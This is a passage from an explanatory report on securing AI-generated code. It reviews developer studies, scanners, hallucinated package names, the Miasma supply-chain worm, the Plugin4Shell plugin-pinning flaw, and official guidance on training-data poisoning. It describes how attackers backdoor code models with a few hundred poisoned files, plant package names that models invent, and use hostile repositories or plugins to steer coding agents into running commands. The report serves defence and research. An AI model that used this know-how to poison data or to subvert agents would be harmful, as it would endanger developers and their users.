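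In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 44 professionals two Java tasks, one with GitHub Copilot and one without, and told them all that security would count. None of the solutions was fully secure, with or without Copilot. On the harder task, 20 of 22 people with Copilot produced working code, compared with 10 of 22 without it. Across both tasks, participants said only 11 times that they had not solved the task securely.

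The developers without AI also left serious flaws, so it is hard to argue from these results that AI tools introduce flaws into otherwise secure work. But because the tools help people finish more software, the total amount of insecure code could rise even if each program is no worse.

### Reviewing what an agent writes and does

Developers who use agents write less of the code themselves, so its security depends more on their review. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professionals about security and then watched them complete coding tasks with Gemini's command-line tool. None mentioned security requirements in their first prompt, even those who had just explained the relevant risks in the interview. Bappy and colleagues conclude that developers now think about security mainly while reviewing code, when they are also under pressure to finish.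 The sample is too small to show how common this is.

A larger survey suggests that careful code review does not protect against everything an agent does. An agent may ask for permission to run a command, install a package or read a password file, and the finished code may show no sign of it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code. Of these, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other respondents. The difference was not statistically significant.

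People who knew about security incidents were not more cautious either. Among people who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. One possible explanation is that people who approve actions freely see more go wrong, so the gap doesn't show that knowledge makes people careless. Still, it suggests that a programme made up mainly of frightening stories is unlikely to change how people respond to approval requests.

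Inspecting diffs, the line-by-line lists of changes to the code, looked more promising. People who did so were less likely to allow four risky types of action, including destructive commands and reading secrets. But 69% of respondents agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the amount of code agents produce. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) also describes developers reviewing less of what agents change. It warns that if agents imitate a project's existing flaws, each flaw can become a template for new ones.

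The survey is self-reported, and Wu and colleagues discarded 380 of 583 submissions, many because people had answered too quickly or more than once. The exact percentages therefore matter less than the gap between reviewing code and approving actions.

### Do instructions, warnings and training help?

The clearest evidence is for giving developers a specific security instruction. In *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) asked 80 freelance developers to program a website's registration page. They randomly assigned the developers to four groups of 20. Some received an extra sentence: "Please ensure that the user password is stored securely," and some were asked to use an AI tool of their choice. The team scored the password storage from 0 to 7.

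| Extra instruction | Average score, first submission | Passwords left in plain text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 15 of 20 |
| Use an AI tool | 0.3 | 17 of 20 |
| Store passwords securely | 4.0 | 3 of 20 |
| Both | 3.3 | 6 of 20 |

The security instruction made a large difference, and adding the AI instruction did not significantly weaken its effect. A later reminder also worked. When the team asked everyone who had stored passwords in plain text to fix the problem, 35 of 41 submitted a new version. In the group with no extra instruction, the average score rose from 1.3 to 5.2.

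In the group asked both to use AI and to write secure code, six of the seven people who didn't use AI left passwords in plain text, but none of the 13 who used it did. Yardim and colleagues take this as evidence that AI helps when someone asks for security. They may be right, but the people who ignored the request to use AI may also have ignored the request for security.

Jost and Mousavi and their colleagues also told participants to consider security, with much weaker results than Yardim's. One likely reason is that Yardim's instruction named a single, well-known task. A general request for secure code leaves developers to work out what could go wrong, and someone who has never heard of cross-site request forgery will not ask a model to prevent it. None of these studies compared specific and general instructions on the same task, so this explanation is a guess.

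Warnings are less dependable. In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior*, Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) gave freelancers a chatbot set up to recommend the outdated MD5 algorithm for storing passwords. They tested security prompts, warnings about insecure suggestions and official guidelines across 76 developers. All three improved security awareness, but 32% of those who were warned still accepted a weak suggestion, mistakenly believing it was secure. Real warnings would probably do worse, because they would miss some flaws and raise false alarms about sound code.

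Developers can also ask the model to check its own work. Mousavi and colleagues reopened 38 of their participants' Copilot sessions and added a request to improve the code using security best practices. In the simpler task, Copilot fixed 13 of 14 cases of an outdated or unspecified connection protocol, but only 42% of cases where the program failed to check which server it was connecting to. In the harder task, it did not mention three of the flaws. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a test in which a security instruction at the start of the prompt reduced vulnerabilities in GPT-4o's code by up to 56%.

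These tests show what a model can do when asked, but participants in the user studies rarely asked. Only two of Mousavi's 44 participants deliberately raised security with Copilot. OpenSSF (2025), a foundation for open-source security, recommends putting security instructions in a file that the coding tool reads every time, so developers don't have to remember them. *Do LLMs Consider Security?* (2025) found that ChatGPT mentioned security before the user did in 69 of 102 conversations, though 42 of those mentions were only general.

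It is less clear whether better prompts help against a poisoned model. The careful participant in Oh's study got safer code by asking repeatedly, but that result comes from one person using one small model. An attacker could also train a backdoor to work even when the user asks for secure code.

The evidence on training is even weaker. Park (2025), in *Aware but Unprepared*, gave 61 undergraduates a coding tool rigged to suggest insecure code, then gave them reports on the flaws in their work. The students often accepted the bad code, although they had taken security courses and said they were sceptical of AI. The 21 who answered a survey after the feedback seemed to trust such code less. But they had also claimed to be sceptical before the exercise, so a change in stated trust is weak evidence of what they would accept next time.

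A proper trial would randomly assign developers to receive training or not, then give them realistic work several weeks later. Some would use a clean tool and others a poisoned one, to separate the two effects that Oh and colleagues could not tell apart. The trial should also count how much sound code developers reject, because if researchers counted only flaws, a developer who distrusted every suggestion would appear to do well.

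### What should an awareness programme teach?

Most advice is for people who use coding tools. People who build datasets and models make different decisions, and one mistake can affect everyone who later uses the model. Oh et al. call developers the "final line of defense" against poisoning, but builders have a chance to stop it much earlier.

The table shows how the two programmes might differ, based on the experiments in this and earlier sections. Nobody has tested either programme.

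| | Data and model builders | Tool users |
|---|---|---|
| Main decision | Whether to train on a file or build on a model | Whether to accept code or allow an action |
| Belief to correct | A few hundred bad files cannot matter in a huge dataset | Code that works is good enough |
| Exercise | Search a dataset for planted poison, then estimate how much is left | Review a working program with one hidden flaw |
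| Measure of success | Poison remaining and clean data lost | Flaws caught and sound code rejected |

Builders should practise on poisoned code that has an accurate description and no trigger, and learn enough statistics to interpret a detector's alarms. Another useful exercise is to name a compromised repository and ask them which of their datasets contain its files and which of their models were trained on those files. Being unable to answer will teach a team more about the value of good records than a lecture would. People who adapt models should practise testing them in the software where the models will run.

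Tool users need a shorter list of habits. Before asking for code, they should state the specific security requirement, such as keeping user input separate from a database command. They should then trace where outside input goes in the code and check who has permission to see the result. They should be especially careful when fixing errors, because it is tempting to accept any change that makes the error message disappear. Agent users should also practise deciding whether to allow an action, separately from reviewing code. Automated checks can catch some of what they miss.

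Someone who fine-tunes a model for a small company and then uses it needs both programmes.

### Who should carry the burden?

Suppliers can use awareness programmes to blame their customers for insecure code. In *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code*, a 2024 report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Ji, Jun and colleagues argue that individual users should not be solely responsible for making AI-written code secure, and that model developers, organisations that produce a lot of code, and policymakers should share the work. They also point out that popular tests of code models check whether code works but not whether it is secure, which may encourage model developers to neglect security.

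The user studies support much of this argument. Developers cannot see what a model learned from, and even specialists accepted bad suggestions when they were in a hurry. Bappy and colleagues found that some developers had invented their own precautions, such as restricting an agent's permissions, without support from their employers or tools. Making individuals responsible also favours large companies, which can afford security teams to help their developers.

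Somebody still has to judge the code, and the model's supplier often lacks the necessary information. The supplier can train a model not to suggest ECB encryption, but it cannot know that only a hospital's billing staff may open a certain record. Someone at the hospital has to state that rule and check that the software follows it. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents supersede human inspection, but even an agent that finds more bugs than a person does cannot enforce a rule it has not been given.

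The fairest way to divide responsibility for security is to give each task to whoever knows the most about it and can do it with the least effort. Suppliers should fix suggestions that would be insecure in almost any program, such as outdated encryption, because one change to the model helps all its users. Organisations should write down their own security rules and include them in both the task and the tool's instructions. Yardim and colleagues likewise describe security instructions as an organisational responsibility. Developers should check whether the code follows those rules, which they can do only if their employer gives them enough time to read it.

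## What protects software when a code model cannot be fully trusted?

Developers miss many insecure suggestions from code models, so teams need other checks before the code reaches customers. Scanners and tests can catch familiar mistakes, and limiting what a program or agent can access reduces the damage from the mistakes they miss. Outside packages need separate checks. In 2026, attackers published malicious packages with valid signatures, and researchers showed that four coding agents could install the wrong code even when a marketplace had pinned the version.

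### From a suggestion to running software

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to add a page to its website where customers can download their invoices. The agent writes the page and installs a package that produces PDFs, but the page doesn't check that each invoice belongs to the customer requesting it. The table shows the defences that could limit the harm.

| Defence | What it can stop | What it can miss |
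|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | Well-known coding mistakes, such as a database query built from user input | Flaws that depend on the program's own rules |
| Security tests | Any misuse that someone thought to test | Everything else |
| Dependency checks | Packages that are unknown, altered or known to be vulnerable | New malware in an approved package |
| Separate review | Code that breaks the organisation's rules | Subtle flaws, especially when the reviewer is in a hurry |
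| Isolated execution | Damage to the developer's computer and network | Flaws in the finished program |
| Limited credentials | Access to data the program does not need | Misuse of data it does need |
| Monitoring after release | Attacks that continue long enough for someone to notice | Harm done before the alarm |

Static analysis would probably miss the flaw in the invoice page, but a test that logs in as one customer and requests another's invoice would catch it. If the agent wrote both the page and the tests, though, it may have overlooked the same rule in both. Limiting the page's credentials would keep an intruder out of the payroll but not the invoices, which the page has to read. Monitoring might show one account downloading thousands of files, but only after some customers' data had been taken.

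Some tools now repair flaws as well as find them. Microsoft (2026) describes a limited preview in which Copilot writes fixes for problems that CodeQL, GitHub's static analysis tool, finds. The preview covers common flaws, including database injection and passwords written into the code. Each fix goes through the team's usual review, and the alert closes after the next scan. A closed alert shows only that CodeQL no longer detects a problem. A developer can get better evidence that the flaw is gone by writing a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code.

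### How common are insecure suggestions?

Published rates of insecure code vary widely, mainly because researchers set different tasks. Veracode, which sells code scanning, tested more than 100 models on 80 short coding tasks for its *GenAI Code Security Report* (2025). Each task was open to a known type of security flaw, and about 45% of the answers were insecure.

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested coding agents on harder tasks, which involved adding 200 features to real open-source projects. Human programmers had introduced a vulnerability when they first wrote each of these features. An agent running Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code for 61% of the tasks, but the code was both working and secure for only 10.5%, so about five in six of its working solutions were vulnerable.

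Semgrep found fewer than one security flaw per hundred functions written by the small model that Improta and colleagues fine-tuned on unfiltered code, a much lower rate than in the other two studies. Those studies chose tasks in which a security mistake was likely, whereas most of this model's functions probably never handled a password or untrusted input. A team that wants to estimate its own risk should look at the security-sensitive parts of its software, because an average over all its code would hide the risk there.

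All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better. A team can get a current figure by having its own model write a few hundred pieces of code for typical tasks, scanning them all, and reading a sample by hand.

Scanners also miss many flaws. In Improta's test, Semgrep found only about 60% of the planted flaws. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers for Vulnerability Detection* (2022), Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner tested six static analysis tools on 192 known vulnerabilities in real C programs. The tools missed between 47% and 80% of them. Combining tools reduced the misses to between 30% and 69%, but left people with more flagged functions to check. People wrote those C programs, so the rates could differ for AI-written code.

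### Why checks should differ in kind

In a hypothetical example, a model makes 100 insecure suggestions. On its own, human review would catch 20% of them, static analysis 60%, and security tests 10%. The number that get past all three depends on how much overlap there is between the flaws each check catches.

| Overlap between the checks | Caught | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| They catch the same flaws as far as possible | 60 | 40 |
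| They fail independently | 71 | 29 |
| They catch entirely different flaws | 90 | 10 |

If the checks fail independently, review leaves 80 of 100 flaws, static analysis leaves 32 of those, and tests leave about 29. If static analysis catches everything that review and tests would find, review and tests add nothing and 40 flaws remain. In the best case, review catches 20 flaws, static analysis catches 60 and tests catch 10, with no overlap, so 10 remain.

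Suppose the team can add one more check to find the 29 remaining flaws. A second scanner with the same rules as the first would catch 60% of all flaws, but none of the 29. Tests for who may open which record would catch only 10% of all flaws, but if the existing checks had missed all ten of those, 19 would remain. In that case, the tests are the better choice, even though they catch fewer flaws overall.

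The same reasoning applies when a team uses a code model to review code. A model that writes an insecure query because it learned the pattern in training may also fail to flag that query in review. A second model fine-tuned from the same parent may miss the same flaw, or even have the same backdoor. A model from another developer is a better choice, though many builders train on similar public code, so its mistakes will not be fully independent of the first model's.

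A team can measure how much its checks overlap by planting known flaws in a copy of its software and recording which checks find each one. If two checks nearly always find the same flaws, the team can drop the more expensive one and spend the money on a different kind of check.

### Packages that do not exist

Most programs use packages, ready-made software that developers download from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A code model sometimes recommends a package that does not exist, because the name resembles those it learned. An attacker can register that name and publish malicious code under it for people to install.

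*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2025) provides the main measurement of how often code models refer to packages that do not exist. In the study, 16 models wrote 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code containing 2.23 million package references. About 19.7% of those references were to nonexistent packages, with more than 205,000 different invented names. The average rate was at least 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

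An attacker benefits most from package names that a model invents repeatedly. The team took 500 prompts that had produced invented packages and ran each ten more times. In 43% of cases, the same invented name came back all ten times. Anyone with access to the model could collect such names in advance.

People install packages whose names code models made up. In 2024 the security researcher Bar Lanyado reported that he had registered an empty package under a name that models kept inventing. It received more than 30,000 downloads in three months. A malicious package with that name would have reached the same people.

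Those rates come from models that are now old. A current coding agent can search the registry before it installs anything, and if a package is missing, it gets an error and can correct itself. But once an attacker registers the name, there is no error to prompt the correction. Even a low rate can be a problem at scale. If a company's agents choose 20,000 packages a month and one choice in a thousand is invented, attackers have 20 chances a month.

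The packages that agents choose can be risky even when they are real. Tencent (2026) warns that attackers can study which dependencies a particular model tends to choose in a given situation, then exploit known flaws in them or poison them. Its researchers call the risk pervasive. They propose a check that runs before the agent's command, and distribute a plugin that performs it.

Developers can train a model to invent fewer package names. Spracklen and colleagues fine-tuned one model on valid package names, which cut its rate of invented names from about 16% to under 3% but also made it worse at writing code. An approved package list works with any model and leaves its coding ability unchanged. The organisation runs its own registry, containing only packages and versions that someone has checked, and blocks its agents from installing anything else. If an agent tries to install an invented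 package, the installation fails, even if an attacker has registered the name.

Someone has to handle requests for new packages, and slow answers will tempt developers to go around the list. Automated checks of a package's age, publisher and source code can cover routine requests, and a person can review unusual ones. The list also needs to name exact versions, because several trusted packages suddenly became dangerous in 2026.

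### Miasma and valid signatures

Miasma is a worm, a malicious program that spreads by itself. It steals developers' credentials and uses them to alter more packages. According to Tenable's *What the Miasma campaign reveals about the new supply chain threat model*, the worm is based on a toolkit that the criminal group TeamPCP released publicly on 12 May 2026, so other attackers can now run similar campaigns.

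A week after that release, attackers published three malicious versions of durabletask, a Microsoft package with about 417,000 downloads a month. OpenSourceMalware reports that all three appeared within 35 minutes and matched no release or automated build in the project's public repository. A registry or customer that required packages to match such a build would have rejected them.

The same rule would not have stopped the attack on Red Hat, the open-source software company, on 1 June. Microsoft (2026) found 32 modified Red Hat packages, in more than 90 versions, all with authentic provenance signatures, which are signed statements identifying the project and build system that produced a package. The signatures were accurate because the attackers had published through Red Hat's own build system, but they did not show that anyone at Red Hat had approved the code.

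BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* describes how attackers used a maintainer's stolen account to start a release from a temporary branch (a separate line of a project's code) without touching the protected main branch. "Every supply-chain trust control in the path passed," the report says. A stricter rule that accepted only packages built from the main branch would probably have rejected these packages.

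On 5 June the campaign reached Microsoft in the attack described earlier, which led GitHub to disable 73 repositories. StepSecurity's *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* describes one malicious change, to the durabletask repository. The figure of 73 therefore counts disabled repositories, not infected ones as some headlines said.

In *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them*, Fadilpašić (2026) attributes the attack to someone forgetting to change credentials that had already been compromised. After a breach, a team therefore has to replace every credential the attacker could have reached, including those of outside contributors.

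Disabling the repositories also hurt people the worm had not reached. One repository contained a tool that other organisations' automated release systems fetched from GitHub each time they ran, and those systems stopped working. Recording an exact version would not have helped, because the whole repository was unavailable. A team that kept its own copy of the tool could have carried on.

In a third case, in July, an attacker stole an access token from AsyncAPI, an open-source project, and added code to branches from which the project publishes automatically (Microsoft, 2026). The resulting packages again had valid signatures. This time the attacker used the project's normal branches, so checking the branch would not have been enough. Requiring a second person to approve each release might have stopped the attack.

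Signatures are still worth checking because a missing or mismatched record is a good reason to refuse a package. The May packages, for example, matched no public build. But a valid signature is evidence only of where a package was built.

After the Red Hat attack, Microsoft recommended that teams stop packages from running scripts during installation, in addition to fixing versions and checking upgrades. This would have prevented the Red Hat malware from starting during installation. It would not have been enough in July, when the malware ran as a program loaded the package. In November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* that two malicious releases of a Microsoft package for building AI agents stole cloud and GitHub credentials whenever Python started.

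Waiting before adopting a new version defends against all of these variations because it gives researchers time to find the malware, but it also delays security fixes. A delay of several days, with an exception for urgent fixes, is a reasonable compromise for most teams.

### Plugin4Shell and fixed versions

Coding agents can install plugins, which add tools and instructions. Marketplaces let people review a plugin and then pin the approved version by its commit ID. The agent should then install exactly that version, even if the plugin's owner later publishes a new one.

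*Plugin4Shell*, a September 2026 disclosure by the security company AIR, showed that this protection could fail in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. The agents requested the approved version of a plugin but did not check that they had received it. Anyone who controlled the plugin's repository could make an agent install other code without the user clicking anything, and the agent would still report the approved version.

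An attacker needed control of the repository, but AIR's earlier research suggests that control is not hard to get. AIR reported that takeovers of the repositories behind 925 agent skills, a similar kind of add-on, affected 134,000 agents. AIR benefits from alarm about Plugin4Shell because it sells its own marketplace and says its customers were not exposed. Its main finding does have independent support, since OpenAI's public changelog lists a change that verifies a plugin's version.

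The fix is small. Constantin (2026) explains in *Plugin4Shell* that the agent has to compare the code it received with the approved version and stop if they differ. The marketplaces could not fully solve the problem themselves because the mistake was in the agent.

Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) gives the position on 27 September 2026:

| Agent | Status |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released in June |
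| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0; AIR confirmed the fix in August |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned, because Google is retiring it |

Anthropic's notes for version 2.1.179 list nine changes but not this one. A team that updates only when the notes mention a security problem would have stayed exposed for at least three months, until AIR published. It is better to install every update to the agent itself after a short delay.

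Specifying a fixed version of a plugin protects a team only if some software checks that the installed code matches what was requested. The team can do this without relying on the agent by calculating a hash of each installed plugin and comparing it with the hash of the copy its reviewers approved. An even simpler option is to keep the approved copies on its own server and let agents install plugins only from there.

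### Limiting what an agent can reach

An agent normally runs with all the permissions of the developer who started it. Trent (2026) argues in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* that teams should treat an agent as untrusted code, because the repositories, plugins and packages it loads can steer it. Even opening a project can be enough to let this happen. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports eight flaws that let a stranger's repository run commands through seven coding agents. Four had no fix when the article appeared.

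Isolated execution limits the harm from such flaws even before anyone finds them. The agent works in a temporary virtual machine that contains only the project and can connect only to approved addresses, such as the company's package registry. When the task ends, the team keeps the proposed code changes and deletes the machine. If the agent installed a malicious package, deleting the machine removes the malware, unless it is also in the changes or the program's list of dependencies.

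The isolated machine should hold few credentials, because Miasma and the November releases were meant to steal them. An agent that edits a website does not need permission to publish packages or read the customer database. If it needs temporary access to a test database, the team can issue a password that works only there and expires within an hour.

Short credential lifetimes help because attackers don't always use stolen credentials immediately. Tenable reports that the stolen login session behind the Red Hat attack was on sale for seven weeks before attackers used it. A session that expired after a day would have been useless by then. But the attackers then had Red Hat's release system issue new short-lived credentials, so the accounts that can request such credentials need protection too.

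Isolation protects the company while the agent works, but it doesn't make the agent's code any safer. The invoice page would still reach customers without the missing check unless a test or a reviewer caught the omission. The program itself therefore needs similar limits once it is running.

### From a report back to the training data

When a team finds an insecure suggestion, fixing the code helps only that team. The model may be writing the same flaw for thousands of other people, so the team should also report it to whoever can change the model. The report should include the model's version, the prompt, the suggestion, the files the model could see, and the agent software and its settings, because a backdoor's trigger may be in any of them. Before sending the report, the team should remove secrets and get permission to share an employer's code.

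Suppose a supplier learns that its model turned off certificate checks in a payment program, which would let an attacker impersonate the bank's server. The supplier repeats the request 200 times, and the flaw appears 30 times, a rate of 15%. It then tries the request in other projects. If the rate stays near 15%, the model has probably learned a common insecure coding pattern. If the flaw appears only in the original project and stops when the supplier deletes one comment, a backdoor is more likely.

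The builder can then use a static analysis rule to find every file in the training set that turns off certificate checks, and look up where those files came from in the provenance records. This is possible even though a single suggestion usually can't be traced to a single file. Thousands of examples spread over many years and owners suggest an ordinary mistake, while a few hundred that appeared within a month from new accounts suggest poisoning.

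If the flawed examples were ordinary mistakes, the builder can remove or correct them before training the next model. If the builder suspects poisoning, it should also examine everything else from the same accounts and warn other builders who may have collected those files. Until the new model is ready, the supplier can add a rule to its editor that blocks the flaw, and customers can add the same rule to their own scanners.

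Builders should keep the prompts that exposed the flaw as permanent tests. If the next model writes code that turns off certificate checks in 2 of 200 attempts instead of 30, the change in the data probably worked. If the rate has not changed, the flaw may come from a parent model.

Training on user sessions can also teach a model to write insecure code. A developer may accept a suggestion and discover months later that it was insecure. If the builder counted the acceptance as a success, it has already trained the model to repeat the flaw. A company like Cursor, which updates its model every few hours, can train on an acceptance long before anyone finds the security problem. Builders can reduce this risk by scanning accepted code before training on it. They can also link later security fixes to the suggestions they corrected, so that the flawed code and its repair become a useful training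 example.

The reports are outside data, so an attacker could send hundreds of false ones to persuade a builder to remove sound encryption code, or attach a "corrected" version that contains a new flaw. Builders should reproduce a problem before acting on a report, and vet any code that comes with it as carefully as code from a public repository.

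## What do official guidance and law ask of builders?

Governments have published much voluntary advice on securing AI data, but none of the main documents deals specifically with training models on code. The binding rules are about disclosure. The European Union and California both require builders to publish a summary of their training data, but neither rule requires anyone to check that data for poisoning or insecure code.

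### Four sets of advice

The NSA and its partner agencies wrote *AI Data Security*, their May 2025 information sheet, mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work. These include American government departments, military suppliers and operators of critical infrastructure. The sheet recommends ten practices:

1. Use reliable sources and record provenance.
2. Check hashes when storing or moving data.
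3. Sign the original data and every revision.
4. Process data on trusted infrastructure.
5. Classify data by sensitivity and control who can reach it.
6. Encrypt it.
7. Keep it on certified storage devices.
8. Use privacy techniques, such as masking personal details.
9. Erase old drives securely.
10. Repeat the risk assessment regularly.

Later parts of the sheet cover outside datasets, poisoning, and data that changes over time. Some of the advice is strict. For example, if a signed database fails its certificate check just before training, the agencies want the builder to abort the run and audit the whole database.

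NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, the eight-country guidance behind several of the intake steps described earlier, is for organisations that develop AI as well as those that use it. The agencies revised it in March 2026. ASD's ACSC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), a list of changes from Australia's cyber security agency, shows new sections on quarantining and testing outside data, testing model performance, assessing supply chain integrity, and revising an organisation's risk management. The section on performance testing includes a warning that a comparison is worthless if someone has also poisoned the reference data.

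SP 800-218A, which the American standards agency NIST published in July 2024, is aimed more directly at builders. It extends NIST's general guide to secure software development to AI models, and is written for the producers of models, the producers of systems that use them, and their customers. NIST asks model producers to check data for signs of poisoning and tampering before training on it, record where the data came from, and note any data of unknown origin.

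OWASP ranks the ten most serious risks to applications built on language models. In the 2026 edition, supply chain risks rank fourth, and data and model poisoning ranks fifth, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Both were one place higher in 2025 and dropped because excessive agency, which means giving an AI system more power to act than it needs, rose from sixth to third.

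For the new edition, OWASP (2026) compared its experts' opinions with thousands of real incidents, and they did not always match. The experts' top risk was prompt injection, which is input that makes a model behave in ways its developer did not intend. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to stop it, so few clean cases reach a public database. Incident counts could understate poisoning even more, because teams can't report backdoors they haven't noticed.

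The older edition has more detail on supply chains. OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* states that published models come with no strong assurance of their origin, which fits the audits of Hugging Face described earlier. It recommends that teams test a model by attacking it in the setting where they will use it, because its maker can tune it to pass published tests. Unlike the other documents, it also covers attacks through adapters, which are small files of learned changes that users add to an existing model, and through online services that convert models between file formats. Attackers have shown they can manipulate these services, so a team that converts a pickle file to a safer format should do the conversion itself.

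| Document | Written for | Binding? | Advice specific to code models |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA data sheet, 2025 | Organisations that use AI | No | None |
| NCSC-NZ supply-chain guidance, 2026 | Organisations that use or develop AI | No | None |
| NIST SP 800-218A, 2024 | Producers and buyers of models | No | None on choosing training code |
| OWASP top ten, 2026 | Developers, data scientists and security staff | No | None in the list of risks |

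A customer can make any of this advice binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract. The lack of detail on code is harder to fix. The data sheet's main examples come from image collections and Wikipedia. NCSC-NZ refers readers with language models to OWASP, whose list covers applications in general. A builder has to rely on research to decide whether to scan training code with Semgrep, or what to do with a repository that has no licence.

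### What ordinary data security leaves out

In *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, a brief for the Atlantic Council think tank, Sherman (2025) argues that most risks to AI data are familiar. The access controls, monitoring and encryption that already protect payroll records can protect training data in much the same way. He makes exceptions for poisoned training data, which requires filtering that existing security standards do not cover well, and for backdoors in a model's behaviour, which require new protections.

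The ten practices in the data sheet illustrate his argument. Suppose an attacker publishes 250 scripts on GitHub and a builder collects them. Encryption preserves the scripts exactly as the attacker wrote them. Access controls don't keep them out, because the builder brought them in. The hashes match, and the builder's signature is valid. Of the ten practices, only the advice on reliable sources directly addresses whether a file was harmful when it arrived, though a thorough risk assessment might at least prompt the builder to ask. Later in the sheet, the agencies recommend filtering, but in much less detail than encryption, for which they name particular standards.

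Ordinary and AI-specific risks are harder to separate when an attacker has to break in. An intruder who alters a stored dataset, or edits a model's weights as in Microsoft's Lazarus experiment, needs access that good controls can deny. Builders therefore need both ordinary security against intruders and filtering of the data that strangers openly contribute.

Sherman also recommends a "Know Your Supplier" policy, borrowed from the checks that banks make on customers. This suits a company that buys a fine-tuning dataset from one firm, but it would not work for a crawl of GitHub, where most suppliers are strangers who do not know their code is being collected. The brief leaves out AI agents for simplicity, so it does not cover the recordings of agents at work that builders now train on.

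### Can a builder outnumber the poison?

The data sheet's most doubtful advice is to add clean data. In May 2025, the NSA and its partners suggested that enough of it can "outnumber" a small number of poisoned samples, so that the model "forgets" them. Later that year, Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor regardless of how much clean text surrounded them. Anyone following the sheet today should know about this finding.

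The advice still helps somewhat against accidental flaws. It may also stop an attacker who has barely enough poisoned data to succeed, but a builder cannot know in advance whether that is the case.

One way the agencies suggest adding data is to make small variations of existing samples. This could make poisoning worse if a builder does it before removing the poisoned files, because the builder will vary those too, and 250 of them could become 500. It is safer to filter first and add variations afterwards.

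The 2026 guidance does not repeat the advice to outnumber poisoned data with clean data, but it refers readers to the data sheet for general data security, where they can easily come across that advice.

### Other advice that fits code poorly

For data crawled from the web, the agencies suggest trusting an item only if it appears in many places. Their example is a picture that has the same caption on many websites, each of which an attacker would have to poison. This works less well for code. Insecure database queries are common because people copy them, so selecting for repetition would favour some of the flaws a builder wants to remove. An attacker can also easily publish the same file from dozens of GitHub accounts.

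The sheet also recommends anomaly detection to find statistically unusual samples before training. This suits poisoned samples with an odd trigger, but Semgrep, a static analysis tool, did much better in Improta's test on insecure code with ordinary descriptions. Static analysis is the better starting point for a code model, yet neither the 2025 sheet nor the 2026 guidance suggests using it on training data. NCSC-NZ recommends it only for the software around the model.

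The agencies advise operators of deployed models to treat a gradual change in performance as a sign of changing data and an abrupt change as a sign of attack. A backdoor may cause neither, so an operator who monitors only average performance might not notice it even after someone has used the trigger.

NCSC-NZ recommends preferring real data to generated data because generation can introduce bias. Builders of coding agents are moving toward generated data, as NVIDIA did when it fine-tuned mostly on another model's agent runs. The recommendation is also hard to follow with recent public code, since nobody can reliably tell which files were written by people and which by a model.

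The 2026 guidance is also too confident about real-world attacks. It states that the 2025 sheet "confirmed" that hostile actors are already poisoning training data. The sheet does say generally that malicious actors use data poisoning, but its detailed cases come from Carlini and colleagues, who showed that such attacks were possible and found no evidence that anyone had carried them out. Builders have good reason to prepare for poisoning without assuming that it is common.

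### What can a supplier certify?

The NSA and its partners advise customers to consider requiring a formal certificate that a dataset or model is free of known compromised data. They say dataset curators should certify, as far as they can, that a dataset contained nothing malicious or inaccurate when they published it. In the same guidance, the agencies acknowledge that it is "currently impractical to prescribe precise methods" for filtering at web scale, and they call the work a best-effort endeavour.

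The word "known" makes the customer's certificate easy to sign. A supplier who never scanned the data can truthfully say it knows of no compromise, while a careful supplier who found 40 bad files and suspects there are more may hesitate. The curator's certificate is too hard to sign, because even a careful curator may be unable to rule out malicious code. Hugging Face warns that The Stack v3 may contain some, so it could not honestly certify that the dataset contains none.

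The sheet's better idea is for suppliers to attest to their filtering methods and provide test results. A supplier might state that it scanned version 3 of a dataset with a named tool and removed everything the tool flagged, and that the tool found 120 of 200 flawed files planted as a test. A customer could check that statement and compare it with another supplier's. The customer would also learn that the tool missed 80 of the planted files, which a simple promise of clean data would hide.

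The agencies also urge caution with any model whose developer offers no such assurance. That probably includes most models today, since Jewitt and colleagues could not link most Hugging Face models even to a named dataset.

### Changes made before publication

In the 2026 guidance, NCSC-NZ notes that hashes and signatures only verify that data matches what its source published, so they do not reveal changes made before publication. The attack on Red Hat three months later exposed the same weakness in software signatures.

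According to the guidance, records of every change to a dataset since its creation would fill the gap and help people identify poisoned data early. That is probably too hopeful. A complete history would include the thief's change to the student's script, but that change would look like any other commit. Something else, such as a scan or a victim's complaint, usually has to raise suspicion first.

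### The European summary

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market to publish a summary of the content used to train it. Free and open-source models are not exempt. A small model that only completes code may not count as general-purpose, but the large models behind most coding agents almost certainly do.

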